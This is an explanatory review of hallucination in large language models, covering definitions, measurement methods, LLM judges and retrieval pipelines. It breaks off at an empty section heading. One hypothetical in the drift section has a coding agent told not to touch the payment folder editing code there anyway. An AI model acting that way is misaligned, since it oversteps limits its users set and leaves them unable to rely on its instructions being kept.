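# Reducing hallucination in large language model outputs: methods, tests and remaining failures

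## Fabricated and drifting outputs, and where mitigations act

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do many search assistants and programming tools. The models' output tends to read well whether or not it is correct. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false, or that the sources it relies on or cites do not support. Output drifts when, over a long session or the life of a project, it gradually departs from instructions or facts that someone gave the model earlier.

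A mitigation is any measure meant to make hallucination or drift rarer or less harmful. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) conclude that no single approach eliminates hallucination, and they recommend combining approaches. A residual failure is any error that occurs with a mitigation in place, including errors the mitigation causes.

### How a model produces text

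Models work on tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, give about 1,300 tokens per 1,000 English words as a rule of thumb. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, in which each token depends on everything before it:

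p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

This formula includes neither truth nor letters, and the absence of letters explains some odd mistakes. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The right answer is 1, but the model receives the word as tokens, not as eight letters.

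A model makes predictions using information from its parameters and its context window. Parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. What the model has learned about capital cities or Python syntax is spread across these numbers, and no one can correct a fact there as they would edit a database entry. This knowledge also ends at the cutoff date of the training data.

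The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens. It holds the instructions, the user's question, any documents the system supplies, the conversation so far and the answer in progress. The model can't use text outside the window, and it may overlook text inside it because, as Sharpton and colleagues point out, models attend unevenly across long inputs.

When a model's parameters and context disagree, it is hard to predict which will prevail. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore a supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training. By contrast, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which, in over 60% of cases, six models dropped an answer they had learned when a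 passage preceded the question, even an irrelevant one. The rate may well differ for current models, but added text can still affect the answer. Conflicts can also arise between two passages in the context or between two things the model learned in training, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of conflict.

A model can also hold a fact and fail to produce it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that two fairly small models had answered wrongly and reworded them without adding information. With about ten rewordings, the models answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once. For another 36%, they gave a confident wrong answer every time. A better prompt may be enough when a model can produce the fact under some wordings, but a missing fact has to come from outside the model.

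Readers cannot see these errors in the prose, because a sentence with the wrong date is as well formed as one with the right date. Grammar and spelling follow regular patterns that models learn in training, but no pattern predicts a birthday that appears once in an obituary. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular assistants what PGGB stands for. None declined to answer, and all three were wrong. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another a closed-end investment fund, and the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

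Models guess in this way because training rewards plausible continuations, even where the training text has too little information to determine the right answer. Later training partly corrects this, but most tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Sharpton and colleagues call hallucination an inherent consequence of generating plausible text, while Kalai and colleagues see it as an unintended result of incentives that developers could change.

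### Three failures

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false statement about the world. When asked for the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, a model answered Queen Urraca of Castile. His mother was actually Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona.

**Some outputs make claims that the supplied document does not support.** The same survey describes a test in which researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model answered "Eihei-ji", a name that appears nowhere in the paragraphs. A reader can identify this failure from the paragraphs alone, without knowing where the mentor went.

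A model **drifts from an earlier instruction** when it follows the instruction at first and later violates it. For example, a programmer tells a coding agent (a model that runs in a loop with tools to read, write and execute code) not to touch the folder with the payment code. The agent complies for two hours, until a test fails because of a problem in that folder and the agent edits the code there. By then the instruction may have left the context window, or it may still be there, followed by thousands of lines of newer text. Ignoring an instruction in the first reply is a different failure, which a reminder later in the session would not have prevented.

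Falsehood and lack of support are different faults, though they often occur together. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) separate them in *HalluLens* with the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the Games were held according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document. The answer Mars would have been false, even though the document fully supports it.

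If a company's handbook is out of date, an assistant can quote it accurately and still give an employee a wrong answer with a correct citation. A statement can also be true but unsupported by the source. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may be right, but the reference text does not contain it. Outputs therefore need to be checked for both truth and grounding, the support of a statement by an identifiable source.

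### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the older standard definition, generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This suited translation and summarization, where a source always exists. Chatbot questions often come without one, and later authors extended the term to cover any fluent factual error.

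Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, show what the stretching has done. A model receives a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might well call this a hallucination, and a researcher who works on general question answering might not. The proposed remedy is to make every evaluation state its assumptions: a reference world W (what is true for this task), a view V (which part of W the model can see) and a conflict policy P (which source wins when sources disagree). An output y to an input x is then a hallucination if at least one claim c in it is false by that standard:

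there is a c in C(y) such that T(x, c) = false,

where C(y) is the set of claims a user can observe in the output, and T assigns each claim the value true, false or unknown under W and P. A claim of unknown status does not count. Zhang and colleagues decide the other way and treat all unverifiable content as hallucination, while conceding that the question is complex. An invented detail that nobody can check is thus an error in one count and absent from the other.

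Bang and colleagues propose defining hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, whether or not the output is true. Under this definition, a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games is out of date but not hallucinating. They argue that the distinction is useful in practice because abstention (declining to answer) prevents hallucination without adding knowledge, while retrieval adds knowledge. The definition is hard to apply, however, because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data.

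Kim and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, because an error with stated uncertainty at least comes with a warning. Only 35% of the 91 papers they audited defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

These choices decide whether retrieval errors count as hallucinations. Suppose a search returns a wrong page and the model repeats it faithfully. Under the definition in *HalluLens*, this is a factuality error rather than a hallucination, because the output is consistent with its input. If outputs are judged against the real world, the same sentence is a hallucination because it is a plausible falsehood. Under the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the answer depends on whether P gives priority to the retrieved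 documents or the outside world.

Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning errors count as hallucinations. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) makes logical fallacies one of its main categories of hallucination, and Alansari and Luqman include faulty logic, such as calculating 5 + 5 × 5 as 50, and ignored instructions. Liu and colleagues exclude cases where an agent correctly understands its situation but chooses a bad plan or disregards the goal. They would presumably still count a wrong calculation, since it states something false.

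The wide definition of hallucination is safer for someone who runs a system, because the user is misled whether the fault lay in the search, the source or the model. But it requires counting false and unsupported statements separately. Ignored instructions are better put in a separate category, since an agent can break a rule without stating anything untrue.

### One request through a system

A customer might ask a retailer's support assistant, "Can I still return a laptop I opened three weeks ago?" The assistant processes the question in several stages before answering, and each mitigation acts at a particular stage.

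| Stage | What happens | Measures that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | The system compares the question with earlier ones and may reply at once | Semantic answer cache: returns an earlier answer when a new question resembles an old one. It saves time and money, and needs controls of its own |
| Instructions | The system loads its standing rules and the conversation so far | Instruction files, which an agent reads at the start of every session; compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary when the window fills; reminders |
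| Documents | The system adds the retailer's policies to the context | Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): searches a collection and adds the passages it finds. Cache-augmented generation (CAG): loads a whole small collection once and reuses the stored computation, the key-value (KV) cache |
| Generation | The model writes an answer, token by token | Abstention; inspection of the model's internal activity |
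| Check | Software or a person examines the draft | Comparison with sources; tests; an LLM judge, meaning a second model that grades the output |
| User | The customer reads the answer and acts on it | Monitoring of complaints, corrections and samples of real traffic |

Suppose the retailer cut the return period for opened laptops from 30 days to 14 last month. The correct answer is now no. If the system returns an answer stored before the change, the customer will get a yes and the model will never run. If the question does reach the document stage, the search may find the old policy page, and the model will report it accurately. A check that compares the draft with the retrieved page will pass the draft because the page supports it. Staff will discover the error only when the customer arrives with the laptop or when one of them compares answers with the current policy.

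Even when retrieval finds the right page, the model may still answer from its parameters or apply the clause for unopened goods. Liu and colleagues note more generally that even with perfect retrieval, a model can misread the facts or fail to resolve a conflict between them. Retrieval changes V, the information available to the model, so it helps most where the answer is a fact in a document. Liu and colleagues expect it to help much less where the truth is the state of a running program. In their example of the limits of abstention, a web agent has no representation of a "Submit" button that is on the page. If the agent reports that it is unsure how to proceed, it avoids a false statement but does not submit the form.

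Sharpton and colleagues say that search and other tools relocate the verification problem. In the laptop example, retrieval means that someone has to check the policy collection, the search and the model's reading of the page, instead of the model's memory of the policy.

Outputs can drift when instructions are shortened or lost during a long conversation. Suppose the retailer's rules forbid the assistant from promising a refund before it has seen an order number. In a short exchange, the rule is close to the question in the context. Forty messages later, compaction may have cut the rule to half a sentence or dropped it. Neither a better search nor a comparison with the returns policy will restore the rule. It has to go into the context again, or a check outside the model has to enforce it.

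Some mitigations act before any request arrives. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort mitigations by whether they address the training data, the training itself or the use of the finished model, and call the upstream ones prevention. A retailer that rents a model from a developer can do little about the model's data or training. It does control the text that goes into the context window, the checks on the output, and whether anyone looks at the answers afterwards.

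## Measuring whether a mitigation works

Suppose a retailer adds a search component to its support assistant and wants to know whether customers now get fewer wrong answers. It has to choose what to count and what to divide the count by, run the same questions with and without the component, grade the answers, and estimate how much of the difference is due to chance. How it does any of these steps can change the result, sometimes by more than the component does.

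### What to count

A test can measure the error rate per claim, per answer or per session. A claim is a single statement that a reader could check, such as the length of a return period, and a long answer may contain a dozen. Error rates rise with the size of the unit. If 3% of claims are false and the errors are independent, about 26% of ten-claim answers contain at least one false claim, and a supplier could truthfully advertise either figure.

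Counting errors per claim suits long answers with citations, because a reader can discard one bad claim and still use the other nineteen. For code, the whole answer is usually the better unit, since one call to a function that doesn't exist can stop the program. Measuring drift requires testing whole sessions. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of breaking an assistant's refund rule, a conversation with forty replies has a 33% chance of at least one breach. A test of single replies would show only the 1% rate, and it would miss drift because every reply would start from a fresh context.

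### What to divide by

Two systems each receive the same 100 questions. System A answers 60 correctly and 36 wrongly, and declines 4. System B answers 50 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 40. With R right answers, W wrong answers and D declined questions, three hallucination rates are in common use:

| Rate | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong out of all questions, W / (R + W + D) | 36/100 = 36% | 10/100 = 10% | 26 points |
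| Wrong out of answered questions, W / (R + W) | 36/96 = 37.5% | 10/60 = 16.7% | 20.8 points |
| Wrong out of questions not answered correctly, W / (W + D) | 36/40 = 90% | 10/50 = 20% | 70 points |

The responses are the same in every row, yet the gap is 21 points in one and 70 in another. Dividing wrong answers by all questions gives the chance that someone who asks a question is misled. Dividing them by answered questions shows how far a customer can trust an answer they receive. Dividing them by the questions not answered correctly, as the benchmark AA-Omniscience does, measures how often a system guesses wrongly when it could have declined. This last rate is easy to misread, because a system with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no refusals would score 100%, the worst possible result.

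Plain accuracy ranks the two systems in the opposite order, with System A at 60 and System B at 50. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −c, System A scores 60 − 36c and System B scores 50 − 10c. B scores higher when c exceeds 10/26, or about 0.38. For returns and refunds, c is probably much higher than that, while for suggesting product names it may be close to zero. Anyone who publishes a test should report R, W and D so that readers can compute the rate they need.

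### The same tasks with and without

The basic way to measure a mitigation is to compare results on the same task with and without it. In a small September 2026 test for Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff*, the operator of a marketplace for AI agents had 16 models extract details such as prices and authors from web pages. Each model did the task once with an instruction to return "null" for missing details and not to guess, and once without it. The instruction cut the share of missing details that the models invented from 70.7% to 20.2%.

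The pages came in pairs that differed by one row, so that one page showed the answer and the other did not. Both contained the same decoy, such as an old price next to the word "Was". The scoring was weak because it covered only the pages without the answer, so an extractor that always returned "null" would get a perfect score. A buyer would also want the results for the pages that did show the answer, because an instruction not to guess may suppress correct answers too.

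The two runs should differ only in the mitigation, which can be hard to ensure with a rented model. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* warns that developers can change a closed model behind its interface without outsiders knowing, so an old score may no longer hold. The retailer should therefore rerun the version without search in the same week as the version with it, rather than compare the new result with a figure from last spring.

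Hugging Face also warns about contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training and scores well from memory. Contamination tends to hide a mitigation's benefit, since the model gets the answers right even without it. The retailer can avoid most of this by using recent questions from its own customers and keeping them private. The set should include questions that the assistant already answers correctly, because a new component can cause it to get them wrong.

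### Grading claims against their sources

Short factual answers can be graded with an answer key, but grading long answers with citations requires reading the cited sources. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for such long answers and an automated judge to grade them. The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations, which will rarely have appeared in models' training data, and half from papers with more than 1,000.

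Each question opens a conversation of three turns. After the tested model answers, a second model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far, and then another. Every question carries an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text. The grading then has four steps:

1. A model extracts individual claims from the answer, keeping only those that attach a statement to a citation.
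2. A planner searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough.
3. The software downloads web pages and PDFs in full and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge model compares the claim with these passages and gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content.

A **reference failure** means that the cited source does not exist or that its details do not match a real one. A **content failure** means that the source does not fully support the claim. One model, for example, cited a real paper on the question set SimpleQA and wrote that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper actually stresses that the answers should not change over time. The reference passes, the content fails, and either failure is enough to make the claim a hallucination:

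H = hallucinated claims / extracted and verifiable claims × 100%

This formula counts a true statement with a wrong citation as a hallucination but ignores a false statement that has no citation. A model that cites sparingly is therefore graded on only part of its output. Fan and colleagues sampled five claims from each answer to keep models from lowering their rate by making fewer claims and to keep long answers from dominating the average. They did this for 100 of the questions in each of the three domains with citations, which gives at most 1,500 claims per domain.

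Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge checks the whole response for packages, imports or functions that do not exist, and H is the share of responses with at least one of these. The headline average across the four domains therefore mixes a rate per claim with a rate per response.

This judge reads sources in full, whereas SAFE, an earlier automated checker, works from the short snippets a search engine returns. In one case SAFE rejected a correct claim about particle physics because the snippets did not mention it. The new judge found the supporting passage in the full text of the cited review.

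### What web search changed

The table gives hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
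| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2. Most of the reduction came from research and medicine. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on coding, though both rises are small enough to be due to chance. The averages alone would not show that search had no visible benefit there.

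The separate verdicts on references and content show which errors search removed. On research questions, GPT-5.2's reference failures fell from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, and its content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%. The judge must fail the content of any claim whose reference fails, so subtracting reference failures from content failures gives the share of claims that cite a real source but misreport it. This share was about 46% without search and 45% with it. However, more claims had a sound reference with search, and among those claims the misreporting rate fell from about 64% to 48%. For Opus 4.5, the same rate fell much further, from 74% to 24%.

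The models' choice of sources may explain part of the difference between them. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. A model that has seen only a paper's title and abstract can cite it correctly and still invent its details. If this explanation is right, giving the model the full text should help more than giving it a better search engine.

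Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the context. On research questions, 4% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. This supports the explanation but can hardly account for the whole rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, and Fan and colleagues did not test them without the earlier conversation. In coding, the rate fell with each turn, apparently because conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one function.

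More reasoning before the answer reduced hallucination in some models. GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of legal claims with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek did no better than the ordinary one. Models that reason more also tend to write longer answers with more references, which gives them more chances to make errors. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, made almost no difference.

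The choice of questions also affects the result. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models often declined to answer about artworks and papers that did not exist, but tended to guess about real but obscure ones. A retailer that tests its assistant only with invented product names may therefore underestimate how often it guesses. Questions about real products that the company sold briefly in 2019 would be a harder test.

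### When the judge is wrong

A language model used as a judge can grade thousands of claims, but it also makes mistakes. To check their judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students grade more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge matched the students' consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content verdicts. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. In a second check, on 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content verdicts.

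Ten answers is a small sample. Even if the 120 claims were independent, 87.9% would be compatible with a true agreement rate from about 81% to 93%. The judge's mistakes also included both overly strict and overly lenient decisions. It failed one reference because the citation ended the article on page 644 instead of 645, and it passed a legal claim that stated a broader rule about puns in trademarks than the court had laid down.

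Two numbers describe such a judge. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real hallucinations that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of sound claims that it passes. If t is the true hallucination rate, then

observed rate = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

and, solving for t,

t = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

If, for illustration, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 87%, an observed hallucination rate of 30% implies a true rate of (0.30 − 0.13) / 0.77, or about 22%. Out of 100 claims, 22 are hallucinations, and the judge flags 20 of them plus 10 of the 78 sound claims, for a total of 30. With this judge, a system that never hallucinated would still have an observed rate of 13%.

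An agreement rate is not enough for this correction. If a judge agrees with humans on 88 of 100 claims, and 30 of the claims are hallucinations, the measured hallucination rate could range from 18%, if all 12 disagreements are missed hallucinations, to 42%, if all 12 are false alarms. Fan and colleagues report agreement but not sensitivity or specificity, so nobody can correct their rates this way without more data.

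Judge error also shrinks the apparent effect of a mitigation. If a mitigation halves the true rate from 40% to 20%, the observed rate with the same assumed judge falls from about 44% to 28%, a reduction of just over a third. The direction of the change is right as long as the judge is equally accurate with and without the mitigation, but its accuracy can differ. Search changes which sources the answers cite, and the judge may be better at reading a web page than a long PDF. The judge could not open the links from Google's search service, so the published results include no Gemini model with search.

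Someone who relies on an LLM judge should therefore have people grade a random sample of claims from both runs, including claims that the judge passed, and compute sensitivity and specificity for each run. The sample has to be reasonably large because the corrected hallucination rate depends heavily on these estimates. With an observed rate of 30% and a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 80% implies a true rate of 14%, while a specificity of 95% implies 29%. Human labels can also improve the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a judge that grades substantially better after it receives examples of hallucinations annotated by people. The claim checkers that some systems run before showing an answer to the user can also miss hallucinations and wrongly flag sound claims.

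### How much could be chance

A score from 100 questions is an estimate of how the system would do on all the questions it might receive. For a proportion p measured on n independent questions, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For the two systems above, the share of wrong answers among all questions is 27% to 46% for System A and 6% to 17% for System B. These ranges don't overlap, so 100 questions are enough to tell the systems apart. Smaller differences are harder to confirm. In Earn an Honest Dollar, GPT-6 Luna invented 5 of 36 missing details and Gemini 3.8 Flash invented 1. Their ranges, 6% to 29% and 0.5% to 14%, overlap, so a rerun could well reverse the order.

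Running the same questions with and without the mitigation allows a more precise comparison, because only the questions whose results change are evidence of its effect. Suppose wrong answers fall from 20 to 14 out of 100. If the mitigation fixed six questions and broke none, coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it fixed eight and broke two, the totals are the same, but coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The second result is weaker evidence that the mitigation works, and it also leaves two new errors to examine.

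Claims from the same conversation are not independent, since one wrong citation can make several of them wrong. The 1,500 legal claims for each model come from only 100 conversations. If the correlation within a conversation is just 0.1, they carry about as much information as 625 independent claims, and the margin of error around a rate of 30% grows from 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points. On that assumption, the difference between GPT-5.2 at low and medium reasoning effort may well be noise, but the gap between either of them and no reasoning is too large to be noise. It is safer to estimate the margin by resampling whole conversations and recomputing the rate many times.

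### When a test wears out

SimpleQA, published in 2024, consists of short factual questions that each have one undisputed answer. It was a useful test while models had to answer from memory, but web search made the questions easy. Fan and colleagues cite scores of 90% for a search version of GPT-4o and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search. About 3% of the test's items are estimated to be faulty, so the ceiling is roughly 97%. The test is therefore saturated for systems with search, meaning that their scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish good systems from better ones.

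A saturated test can make a useful mitigation look ineffective. A system that already scores 95% has about two points left to gain. To detect a gain that small reliably, the retailer would need about 1,500 questions in each run if the two runs used different questions. Saturation also depends on the setup, so SimpleQA has little room left for systems with search but may still show differences between models that answer without it.

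HalluHard was designed to stay difficult even when models can search, but its published results are for models released between August and December 2025, so some of them are probably out of date. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports in Russian on a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. HalluHard's reference failures, which affected 28% to 39% of research claims without search, are therefore the most likely to have become less common. Content failures may last longer, since a model can learn a paper's title from thousands of other texts but can usually learn its details only from the paper itself.

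### Right once and right every time

Models pick tokens partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. A test that asks each question once estimates the average error rate but cannot show whether the errors are scattered or always fall on the same questions. To separate these cases, a test can ask each question k times and report two scores. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of the k attempts is right, and passᵏ counts it only if all k are.

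If a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, its pass@4 is almost 100% and its pass⁴ is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. A second attempt or a vote among several answers would then catch most errors. If the model instead always fails the same 3% of questions, both scores are 97%, and repetition doesn't help because the model needs new information.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, applied these scores to elementary tasks. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family consists of an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The strict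 score requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and the variants.

The five best of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They scored 100% when one success in repeated tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with just over 92%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The leading models could evidently solve these tasks, but not every time. Results were more mixed on the factual questions that Kim and colleagues reworded, where over a third of the questions drew a confident wrong answer under every wording.

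Rojas's estimate that the leading model still fails about one in thirteen easy questions is too high, because the score applies to whole families of questions and the test left out easy questions that earlier models always got right. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little to a text-only assistant. For such an assistant, the gap between the average and the strict score is more informative than the ranking.

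The retailer can apply the method by asking each of its 100 questions five times, with and without search, and reporting both the average share of wrong answers and the share of questions answered correctly all five times. Rewording some of the repeats brings the test closer to what customers will type. Repeats don't add new situations to the test, so the retailer should compute the margin of error from the 100 questions, not the 500 answers.

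## Retrieving documents before the model answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model look up information, such as a company's returns policy, in a document collection instead of recalling it. Staff can change the answers by editing the collection, without retraining the model, and readers can trace an answer to a page. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, list both among the method's benefits. Errors remain because each of the several steps between the question and the answer can fail in a different way.

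### From a document collection to an answer

A policy manual is usually too long to send to the model with every question, so software first splits it into passages, called chunks, of perhaps a few hundred tokens each. It can cut at a fixed length or at headings, and neighbouring chunks can overlap. Short chunks match narrow questions well but leave out context, while long ones mix several topics. A split typically fails by separating a rule from its exception. For example, "30 days for all goods" lands in one chunk and "14 days for opened laptops" in the next, and the model receives only the first. Splitting affects tables most, because a row means little without its column headings. In *Sufficient Context*, a Google study of RAG, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept sentences and tables whole where they could, and repeated the headings in every piece of a table they had to split.

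An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The same model has to convert the question, so a team that switches embedding models must convert the whole collection again. Embeddings can confuse texts that sound alike but differ in substance. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes two such cases in the legal research tool Lexis+ AI. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule on mistakes of fact in criminal trials, the tool retrieved a source on moral turpitude, a different concept. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it retrieved a case whose plaintiff was named William Luther. Many systems also run a keyword search, which handles exact names and product numbers better.

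The search compares the question's vector q with each chunk's vector d, most often by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here ‖q‖ is the length of the vector q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way. Real vectors have hundreds of entries that nobody can label, but two are enough to show how a ranking can go wrong. Suppose the first entry stands for returns and the second for opened electronics. The laptop question is (0.8, 0.6), the general returns page (1.0, 0.3) and the section on opened laptops (0.4, 0.9). The general page scores 0.94 and the laptop section 0.87, so a system that keeps only the best match would leave out the laptop section and its 14-day rule.

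Systems keep the k best chunks, often five or ten. A larger k finds more evidence but also brings in more distracting text, and the benefit levels off. When Joren and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, somewhat more of their questions became answerable, but raising it to 10,000 made almost no further difference. The search also returns k chunks even if none is useful, unless someone sets a minimum score. Cosine similarity doesn't measure whether a chunk is valid, so last year's returns page matches the question as well as this year's. Systems need separate filters for dates, regions and product lines.

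Follow-up questions are also hard to search with, because a question like "And if I opened it?" contains little to match. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review of legal studies, cites a 2025 test of legal consultations over several turns in which the best system found only 33% of the relevant material. The usual remedy is to have a model rewrite the follow-up as a complete question before the search.

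A reranker processes the question and each retrieved chunk together and scores the pair. This is slower than comparing vectors but better at distinguishing similar chunks, such as one about opened goods and one about unopened goods. A system might fetch fifty chunks by cosine similarity and keep the reranker's top five. The reranker can't recover a chunk that the first search missed, and it may leave the right chunk out of the top five.

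Next, software assembles the prompt from the instructions, the chunks and the question. The team decides on the order of the chunks, whether each includes its title and date, and whether the model may say that the passages don't contain the answer. A length limit can cut off the last chunk without warning, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of long prompts. Finally, the model writes the answer, but it can still misread a passage or answer from memory.

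An engineer with a wrong answer in hand can usually find the faulty step by following the right passage through the logs:

| What the logs show | Step that probably failed |
|---|---|
| No single chunk contains both the rule and its exception | Splitting |
| The top chunks share names or wording with the question but concern another subject | Embedding |
| The right chunk ranks just below the cut, or an outdated copy ranks above it | Similarity search |
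| The right chunk is among the fifty candidates but not the five kept | Reranking |
| The right chunk is among the five but missing from the prompt, or has lost its date | Prompt assembly |
| The right chunk is in the prompt and the answer contradicts it | Generation |

Tracing an error to retrieval or to the model requires logs that contain the exact prompt. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents the legal tools had retrieved, but not which excerpts reached the model. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court, they could not tell whether the excerpt lacked the key passage or the model failed to use it.

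### Searches that the model directs

The pipeline above searches once. That is too few for a question such as "Does the warranty on my last laptop cover the battery?", because the system has to look up the order before it knows which warranty to search for. In agentic search, the model issues its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such systems, describe the process as a loop. At step t, the model chooses an action aₜ given its working memory Mₜ, which starts with the user's question:

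aₜ ~ π(· | Mₜ)

The model's policy, π, gives the probability that it picks each possible action: searching, reasoning, calling another tool or stopping. If it searches, the result oₜ is added to the memory, giving Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}, and the loop continues until the model stops or reaches a step limit. Unlike a system that searches only once, the model can rephrase a query that finds nothing useful and try again.

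The same memory lets an early error affect every later step. Suppose the order lookup returns the wrong laptop. The model then searches for that laptop's warranty, finds the current page and quotes it correctly. A check of the answer against its citation will pass, even though the answer is about the wrong laptop. Mishra and colleagues list compounding hallucination among the main risks of these systems, but they base this on the systems' design and do not measure it.

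*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of 18 legal agents, labels errors throughout each run and sorts them into 27 subclasses. It found that agents sometimes reached the right answer for the wrong reasons, which a test that grades only final answers would count as success. The errors also clustered by agent framework and legal task, so a team can't assume that its agent has the same weak points as another. To spot a steered search, a team can check the logs for a name or number that appears in the later queries but not in the user's question or any reliable record. The retailer could use software to confirm the order number and laptop model before the second search begins.

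### The test of commercial legal research tools

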